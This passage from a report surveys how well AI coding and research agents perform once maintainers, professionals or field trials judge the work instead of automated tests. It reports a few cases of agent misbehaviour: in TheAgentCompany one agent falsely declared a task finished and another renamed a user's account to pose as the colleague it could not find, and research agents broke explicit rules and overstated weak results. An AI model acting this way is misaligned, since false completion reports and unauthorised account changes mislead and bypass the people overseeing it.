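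The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI and 47 written by people for the same sort of issue. The AI-written ones came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the AI-written pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 failures to check whether the tests reject good work. They covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one issue. METR therefore counted all other failing changes as ones that a maintainer would also reject.

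The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it had stood at the time. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They may have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the projects had already merged the human changes. Maintainers saw the same issue several times with different models' solutions, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

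The reviews differed from normal practice in two ways. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. Ignoring missing tests favored the agents, since all four passing submissions in the 2025 study had too few tests.

### Adjusting for the human changes that maintainers turned down

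The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had already merged them all. An AI-written change as good as a typical human one could therefore still have about a one-in-three chance of rejection. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, which means its changes are accepted half as often as the human ones.

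METR reports that the five models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points above their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points above them after it. From those gaps, we can calculate that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged about 22.7%. Dividing 22.7 by 0.68 gives the adjusted score of 33.4%. METR says that even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

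The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject equally good human and AI-written changes for the same reasons and at the same rate. That is plausible if they were fussy, or if their standards had risen since the original merge. They rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so most of their objections were probably small. But if they recognised some of the human changes and approved them with less scrutiny, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too big.

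The 68% also comes from only 47 changes. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Adjusted scores were still about half of the test scores when METR used a more lenient standard, counting a change as good enough if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

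Maintainers' grades matched closely on METR's internal issues, but the March study gives less reason to think that maintainers share standards. Apparently only one reviewer graded each change, so the study did not measure agreement directly. However, maintainers turned down a third of their own projects' past work, so they were probably applying some personal taste. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the study can't show whether its larger gap reflects a strict project or a strict reviewer.

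METR also looked at whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at release are included. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. METR treats these results as weak evidence, and five models are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

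The difference looks larger when METR converts it into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, and about eight minutes if a maintainer had to accept the change. GPT-5's horizon fell from 39 minutes to two. The exact figures are uncertain because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short and similar in length. But both measures use the same task lengths, so converting outsiders' hours into insiders' hours would not explain the drop.

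### How FrontierCode grades a change

Hiring maintainers to read every submission is slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark that grades submissions automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

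The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with general guidelines on testing, linting and style, like those in an AGENTS.md file. It has to infer from the code what else the maintainer wants.

For each task, the maintainer writes a list of weighted criteria and marks some as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, however well it does on the other criteria. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, suppose the blockers on a task are worth 70 points and two style criteria are worth 20 and 10. A change that misses only the 10-point criterion scores 90%.

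Programs and AI models check the criteria in several ways:

- Hidden tests check that the change works. If the agent has chosen a different name for a function, an AI model can adapt the tests to fit.
- The project's own commands check that the code builds and has the right format.
- The agent's tests have to fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the problem.
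- Limits on the files and lines changed catch agents that rewrite more than they need to.
- An AI model judges readability and project conventions against the maintainer's written description.

Adapting the tests avoids the naming problem that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Each task's author also tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, and writes a good but unusual solution to make sure that it isn't rejected.

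One task in Lu and colleagues' article requires a function called LOG_WARNING, which the software should use for all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, only the first line would be saved. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Claude's solution failed.

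This is the kind of difference Naur described, but a good programmer could see the problem without having worked on the project, so a maintainer's standard doesn't necessarily depend on knowledge of the project.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should be able to work out from the instructions and the code. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

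Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in a comparison by its maker, Anthropic. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ran at a lower effort setting than Fable.

Changes that clear the blockers can still lose marks for style, so the share of Fable's changes that clear them is at least its score of 49.1% and probably higher. The remaining 50.9% is therefore not the share that maintainers would reject. Lu and colleagues report no results for human contributors and make no adjustment like METR's for human changes, so the score doesn't show how Fable compares with a person. The standard may also be stricter than the one the projects apply themselves. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution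 differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers at Cognition found cases that the original didn't handle.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, so outsiders can't check whether a competent stranger could have inferred each blocker. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that a leaderboard should publish its audit results and the hidden requirements its tests assume. Cognition's researchers solved a random selection of the first version's tasks themselves to see whether the instructions were clear and the grading fair, which is somewhat reassuring, though they work for the company that designed the benchmark.

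### How much of the gap is missing context

Maintainers reject working code for several reasons, and only some involve knowledge the agent lacked. METR's published categories don't separate these reasons cleanly. "Code quality", for instance, covers both breaking a project's written rules and writing unnecessarily long code. The examples give a better idea of why maintainers rejected the code.

Maintainers reject some work because the agent ignored written rules. The prompt in the 2025 study told the agent to run the project's linting steps, but three of the four passing submissions still had formatting, linting or typing errors. These rules count as context under METR's definition if most outsiders don't know them, but the agent could have read and applied them, so it isn't clear that more information would have helped.

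Knowledge of unwritten standards is closer to what a newcomer lacks. In the case of the emoji function, a regular contributor would probably have known that stdlib-js could already count the characters. Another passing submission in the 2025 study was a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the maintainer's returned nothing. The tests didn't cover this, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell from the instructions which was right. A maintainer would presumably have known, and an outsider might have found out from a similar function linked in the issue.

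Changes that break code elsewhere are harder to classify. A long-time contributor may remember which parts of a project depend on each other, but an agent can find many of these dependencies by searching the code and running it. In the March study, the benchmark's tests missed the breakages that maintainers reported, so an agent would have needed other checks to find them.

Other failures are plain errors. One of the Hypothesis issues was a request to support a new kind of type definition. The agent's code ignored any custom rule a user had set up for such a type, and it failed two tests. The agent made this error even though a commenter on the issue had said to handle the new kind "in much the same way" as an existing one and had linked to the relevant code.

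GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often, with 61 and 63 changes that went to reviewers, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Missing information can't explain that difference, because all five models worked from the same issues and the same code. The difference may come from training, which would also fit METR's finding that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

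METR doubts that missing context explains the 2025 result. Its staff read all 18 issues and concluded that an agent could solve them without private knowledge, because both projects communicate entirely in public. The agent also had internet access and instructions to search for relevant discussions, so it is unlikely to have failed because it lacked a fact that nobody had written down. But the staff were judging whether an agent could solve the issues, not the harder question of whether a newcomer could also meet the maintainers' standards on the first attempt, which can't be settled by reading the issues.

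METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and the March study compared the agents' first attempts with the final versions of human changes that projects had merged. A comment such as "we already have a function for this" gives a contributor missing context in one sentence. Agents might close much of the gap in a second round, though a maintainer would have to spend time writing the comments.

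METR also suggests better prompting, which it thinks could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. In 2025 it proposed prompts written for a particular project, with examples of good work. If such prompts worked, most of what the agents lacked would turn out to be knowledge that somebody could write down. The experiments with AGENTS.md files don't show whether they would work, because they scored the agents only with tests.

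FrontierCode supplies written guidelines and grades style, yet the best model still loses about half the marks. More computing doesn't seem to fix this. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum effort setting, which cost an average of $44.70 a task, than at the setting below. This could be because some of the requirements were impossible to infer, or because the extra effort went into changes that nobody had asked for.

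None of these studies shows how a skilled human newcomer would fare with the same reviewers. If maintainers rejected newcomers' first drafts as often as the agents', the gap would largely reflect unfamiliarity with the project, but if they accepted many more of them, agents would be worse than people at working out what maintainers expect. METR's study of its own issues comes closest to testing this. Maintainers in that study would have merged three of the contractors' four submissions, one with quibbles.

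## Tests built from whole jobs and research projects

Maintainers' reviews show whether a change is good enough to merge, but the agent still starts from a single issue that someone else chose. An employee can ask colleagues, search old files and have some say in what to do next. Several tests since 2024 include more of these conditions, and one also compares agents with people who were new to the job.

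### A simulated firm with colleagues to ask

For *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Xu, Song and colleagues simulated a small software firm on a set of servers, with a code repository, shared documents, a project planner and a chat program. AI models played the employees. Agents attempted 175 tasks in areas such as software engineering, finance and human resources, and some required them to get information from a simulated colleague. Programs checked most of the work in stages, and an AI model graded the parts that programs couldn't check.

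The best agent initially completed 24% of the tasks, and the best in a 2025 update completed about 30%. Those scores are long out of date, but the way agents dealt with their colleagues is still interesting. One agent asked a simulated employee whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right colleague in the chat program, so it changed a different user's name to that colleague's.

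A simulated colleague has only the information its designer wrote for it. It could tell an agent that the organisation wants a quick patch, if the designer had thought of that preference, but it couldn't pass on a maintainer's feel for fragile code. The agents also started each task afresh, so they couldn't use what they had learned about the firm from earlier tasks.

### Jobs packaged for a stranger

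For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan et al. recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. Each professional wrote a request, attached the files needed to carry it out, and produced an answer. A model attempting the task has no colleagues to consult. Other members of the same occupation compared the professional's answer with the model's, without being told which was which. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

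Someone who knew the job had already decided what needed doing and which files mattered. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working this out often takes effort in real work, and that they left out tasks that rely on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. Having this context supplied evidently helps, since GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the prompts.

The choice of graders also limits what GDPval can detect, because graders share the task writer's occupation but not the writer's employer. If a model's report breaks a custom of the writer's firm that the request doesn't mention, the grader can't tell. A high score therefore shows that the work would satisfy a competent outsider in the same field, but a manager at the firm might expect more.

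Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives agents less neatly organized material. Surge AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, has a tax benchmark of 50 assignments written by tax experts. An agent gets a client's request and a folder of typically about 30 records, some of which conflict. In one assignment, the client believes that a silo-services company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs shows them working in five states.

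Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the experts' criteria, so a more lenient rule would give a higher rate. The example that Surge AI describes in most detail shows a failure that missing context doesn't explain. A client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would preserve a tax break, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027, because owners must have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time. Both models had Anna's dates, and the rule is general tax knowledge, but Astra addressed only the question she asked.

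Experts also checked that each assignment was solvable, so the necessary facts should be in the folder or in an expert's general knowledge. An agent can fail by overlooking the crews' log, but not because the only person who knew about the other four states was unavailable.

### Why freelance projects suit outsiders

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

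In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These are real jobs, but only of the kind that clients give to freelancers. A client who hires a freelancer has to be able to describe the work to an outsider. If a job depends on years of earlier decisions, explaining it may take longer than doing it, so the client gives it to an employee instead. Outsiders also need time to get started, which rules out some short jobs. On METR's internal issues, contractors needed over an hour more than maintainers did. That delay would matter little for a 29-hour animation, but it would make hiring someone for a five-minute fix pointless. Mazeika and colleagues then narrowed the selection further by leaving out work that requires a team or continual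 contact with the client.

This selection makes the index a poor guide to an employee's job, but it also makes the agents' failures easier to interpret. The freelancers were outsiders too, so years of experience at the client's company can't explain why Fable's work was worse than theirs on 58.7% of the projects. The freelancers may still have had some advantage, since a freelancer can usually ask the client a question or revise a draft, and the agent had only the brief. But many of the failures in 2025 were much more basic and wouldn't have been prevented by a longer brief, such as files that wouldn't open or videos that stopped far too early.

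Scores have since risen by nearly 39 percentage points in 13 months on projects whose briefs were already written. This is evidence that missing context was not the main cause of the earlier low scores. If most of the projects had depended on facts that only the client knew, better models would have gained much less.

### METR's longer tasks and its judgement tasks

The human times for the longest tasks in METR's earlier collections were mostly estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It used estimates for the other 26, and an estimate depends on whether the estimator imagined a newcomer or someone who already knew the material.

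The choice of tasks also affected the results. When METR revised its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that it needed to define more carefully which population of tasks it wanted to measure, in line with Brunswik's approach.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a newcomer to a 27-hour task lost 64 to 93 minutes at the start, as on METR's internal issues, the delay would take up only 4–6% of the time. But 27 hours is only about a sixth of the month that Kwa and colleagues suggest a new employee needs to settle in, so no task of that length can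 require everything a person learns in the first month, let alone the first two years.

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks whose results are hard to score automatically. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The two verdicts on evaluation design are hard to reconcile unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful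 to its staff.

Designing an evaluation for METR could easily depend on context. METR's researchers know which ideas they have already tried, what they have the resources to run, and which questions they most want answered. A good researcher from another organisation might propose something that METR abandoned a year ago. The results would be easier to interpret if METR had also asked outside researchers to design evaluations, and its staff had rated those designs alongside the models' designs.

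Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on a set of rated conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. A person can spot a weak premise in a philosophical argument without having worked at METR. The models fell short on these arguments too, so missing context probably isn't the whole explanation for their results on judgement tasks. They may be worse at recognising a good argument, or they may have different tastes from the human raters.

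METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its performance on the contest. METR still thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Training speed is easy to optimise because an agent can measure it after every attempt, but an agent designing an evaluation has no comparable way to measure whether METR's staff will want to use the result.

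According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported a similar gap in its own work, where its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. The employees' tasks were more difficult and harder to check, and they presumably required more knowledge of OpenAI's projects, so people disagree about what the gap means.

### Two unpublished research questions

Research is a severe test of judgement because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access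 to the web, but it didn't have the original paper or its findings.

The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge whether an answer made progress, which an ordinary reviewer might not be able to do. They clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help.

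| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Lack of context is an obvious explanation, since the authors had months of experience with the question that the agents lacked. Some of the agents' behavior fits this. They tested their ideas on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Someone who had spent months on the problem might have known which data would settle it.

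Most of the other evidence points to poor judgement. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own, so they didn't fail because they lacked a good starting idea. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

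The agents didn't run out of resources either. Each one spent less than half of its model budget and stopped with hours to spare, although its paper didn't meet its own standard for success. They also broke explicit rules on the length of the paper and on how much time to spend exploring. Missing context doesn't explain these violations, because the agents had been given the rules.

The standard for a publishable paper is harder to classify. It resembles Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but it isn't task context because most experts in the field share it. An agent without it would have trouble in any machine-learning group.

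Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. Both models now have stronger successors. It would also help to know what a capable researcher from outside the authors' group could have done in the same six days. If that person's paper had been almost as bad, six days would look too short for anyone new to the question.

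### Carrying knowledge from one task to the next

A test designer can copy a firm's documents and write instructions for simulated colleagues, but can't copy what people learn from months of working together. For example, people learn which warnings to take seriously by ignoring a few and seeing what happens. An agent could get that experience only by doing successive tasks on the same project, with its earlier mistakes still in the code.

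The tests described so far mostly avoid this by starting each job from scratch. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study worked on one project for six days and had to live with their early decisions. They had difficulty following instructions and abandoning bad ideas, which suggests that more time on a project doesn't automatically help an agent the way it would help a human employee. *SWE Context Bench*, also from 2026, carried knowledge between related tasks, but only as records and summaries of earlier attempts.

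An older test comes closer to simulating months on the job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee over many simulated days. The best model made more money on average than the one human tester. But every model had runs in which it lost track of the business, for example by assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and failed to recover. These breakdowns didn't coincide with when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them. Models have improved greatly since. The test also leaves out much of what makes project knowledge hard to acquire, because the agent runs the business alone and doesn't have to learn why earlier employees made the choices they did.

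A more direct test would give the fiftieth task in a real project to two copies of the same agent, one of which had done the first 49. If the experienced copy did better, the difference would show how much it had learned from the earlier tasks. Giving a third copy only the experienced copy's notes would show how much of that benefit the notes alone could provide.

The comparison would differ slightly from the same test on people. Unless its developers retrain it, an agent can draw on its past experience only through what it has saved, such as notes, code and a record of its earlier work. A person who has spent months on a project may also have learned a skill that none of the files record. Having human newcomers do the same 50 tasks would show whether that skill matters. If it does, they should do better than the agent on the later tasks, even if both did equally well at the start.

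## Field studies of AI in ongoing projects

In an ongoing project, someone who knows the work usually chooses a task for the AI, describes it and checks the result. That person can supply much of the missing context along the way. Field studies therefore measure what people and AI achieve together, while benchmarks test an agent working alone on an unfamiliar project.

### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

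METR ran the best-known field study between February and June 2025, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. The models they used are long out of date, so the result is historical and doesn't measure current AI.

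Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Without the coin flip, developers would have used AI on the jobs that suited it, and METR would have been comparing different kinds of work. Listing the jobs beforehand was also important because earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests, and AI can raise both counts without getting more done, for example by writing longer code.

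In a METR study, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The people METR asked had on average expected AI to speed the developers up, and the developers still believed afterwards that it had.

| Estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
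| Measured | +19% |

On these averages, a job that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, and the developer would have believed AI had cut it to 80. The developers still had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent the rest prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said working this way took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

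### How much familiarity explains

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of the five concern context: the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code.

Only the second of these means that the AI did worse because it lacked context. Suppose using an assistant takes half an hour of prompting and checking but saves the time a person would have spent finding their way around the code. Even if the assistant does the same work for both, a newcomer who would have spent 90 minutes on that gains an hour, while a maintainer who would have spent ten minutes loses 20.

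The evidence on familiarity comes from developers' ratings of the second half of the tasks. They rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert), and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they rated 4 or 5 for experience, and on those they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. It is weaker evidence about project knowledge, because a developer can be an expert at a type of task, such as writing a certain kind of test, in any project. All 16 developers knew their projects well, and no newcomers did the same tasks for comparison. Becker and colleagues also acknowledge that the trial was too small to test so many explanations reliably.

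They point out that developers in earlier trials, who had less experience with the code, finished 21% and 56% faster with AI. But those trials also differed in other ways. In the second, developers wrote a very basic web server, which requires no knowledge of any project and probably resembles many examples in the models' training data.

The evidence on unwritten knowledge consists entirely of developers' comments. One said that the AI often behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, and found this very hard to explain to the model. These comments fit Naur's account well, but METR didn't measure how often such problems occurred or how much time they took. METR also sometimes asked developers about its own hypotheses, which may have influenced their answers. The developer's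 own knowledge was incomplete in at least one case, where Cursor found a function for use in tests that the developer hadn't known was in the project.

Another possible explanation, simpler than missing context, is that the models weren't good enough yet. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and over half of the developers often had to make major changes to its code. In their later review, METR's staff read 18 issues from the trial and thought an agent could solve them without private knowledge.

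Whatever caused the slowdown, the developers in this trial could give the AI information it lacked, and the time they spent doing so is included in the 19%. The trial is therefore good evidence on whether maintainers finished sooner with early-2025 AI, but it provides little evidence on how the AI would have performed without them.

### The follow-up and the developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

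| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The intervals overlap a great deal, and both of the later ones include no effect. Taken at face value, though, the estimates show the returning developers going from losing time to saving it. They presumably knew their projects at least as well as before, so their familiarity can't have been a permanent obstacle to benefiting from AI. The new developers saved less, although METR had recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where an insider's knowledge should matter less. If familiarity were the main influence, we would expect the new developers to have saved more.

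METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

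A coin flip can't correct for this, because it comes after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. For example, a developer might have ten jobs that each take two hours without AI. If AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts each of the other four to half an hour, it saves 30% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the four jobs that benefit, AI saves only 11% of the time on the remaining seven.

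Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended tasks because they were harder to describe for the study.

The second trial had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high values.

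The missing tasks may also have changed what the trial measured. If developers mostly held back jobs that an agent could do with little explanation, a growing share of the remaining tasks would have depended on an insider's knowledge.

### Estimates that don't require anyone to stop using AI

METR has since tried methods that need fewer resources. In one, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of seven technical staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates implied that the work went about 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI.

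The result depends on which engineer's time the language model estimates. On one of METR's internal issues, a contractor took 93 minutes and a maintainer took five. If a maintainer did that job in five minutes with AI, and the model estimated the time for someone like the contractor, this method would attribute a nearly 19-fold time saving to AI, even though all of it would come from the maintainer's knowledge of the project.

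In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot trial in which everyone had AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, so people have less reason to refuse to take part. But it compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it uses a fixed task outside anybody's own project, so participants again lack an insider's advantage.

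### Agents' pull requests in public projects

Agents now submit pull requests to thousands of public projects, where anyone can see whether the maintainers merged them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 agent pull requests with 567 human ones. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a survey of such research, the agent was Claude Code and the human pull requests came from the same authors and projects. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) covers far more pull requests. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied only popular projects and excluded pull requests on which no human had commented.

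| Study | Agent | Agent's pull requests | Merged | Human ones merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | Claude Code | 567 | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| Peralta and colleagues | OpenAI Codex | 3,989 | 71% | not studied |
| Peralta and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 1,429 | 59% | not studied |
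| Peralta and colleagues | Claude Code | 213 | 61% | not studied |

Claude Code's rate is 23 percentage points lower in one sample than in another, while the gap between Claude Code and the people it was matched with is seven points. These rates depend heavily on which projects and pull requests the researchers include.

They also depend on which jobs people delegate. If a maintainer gives an agent only jobs that need no explanation, the agent can have an excellent record without any knowledge of the project. If the maintainer then delegates harder jobs, the record may get worse even as the agent improves. People can also correct or discard an agent's work before anyone else sees it.

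METR's March study of maintainers' reviews gives some idea of how much this human help matters. Maintainers would have merged AI-written changes that nobody had corrected or filtered beforehand on only about 23% of the issues, compared with 84% for Claude Code in public projects. Human help probably explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it, because the projects and models also differed.

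### Why maintainers turn agents' work down

Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests by hand. In 36% of them they found a technical failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31% had fallen victim to the workflow. For example, they duplicated other work, or a later change had replaced them. In the remaining 33%, nobody had left a visible reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejections in a different way:

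- 38% had received no meaningful human review.
- 31% had a problem with the pull request as a whole, such as duplicating another one or adding a feature that nobody wanted.
- 22% had a problem with the code.

Peralta and colleagues have no category for missing project knowledge, and the other study's categories are too broad to isolate it, so there is no good figure for how often it is the reason a pull request isn't merged. Some of these cases are probably counted under the existing categories. Suppose an agent submits a thorough repair in the crash example, where the organisation wants a quick patch. If the maintainer closes the pull request without comment, it is classified as having no visible reason. If the maintainer merges someone else's quick patch instead, it is classified as a workflow problem, and neither classification counts it as the agent's failure.

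Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections greatly overstate agents' errors, which is right if an error means code that doesn't work. But someone who duplicates a colleague's work or builds an unwanted feature has usually failed to find out what the project's members are doing or planning, a mistake we would expect from a stranger. An agent could avoid many duplicates by searching the open pull requests, but it could avoid unwanted features only if the maintainers had written down their plans or would answer a question.

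Human contributors have the same problem. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* cites a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues that found duplication and conflict with a project's goals to be common reasons for closing open-source pull requests.

Reviewers helped fill in what agents had missed in 56 of 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of these, they gave feedback that the agent acted on, and in the other 28 they changed the code themselves. According to Peralta and colleagues, reviewers commonly dealt with missing tests, the settings for automatic checks, or the project's conventions, and the core of the change was usually fine. They intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and one of Codex's 167. The difference may be due as much to the projects as to the agents, since some projects review more strictly.

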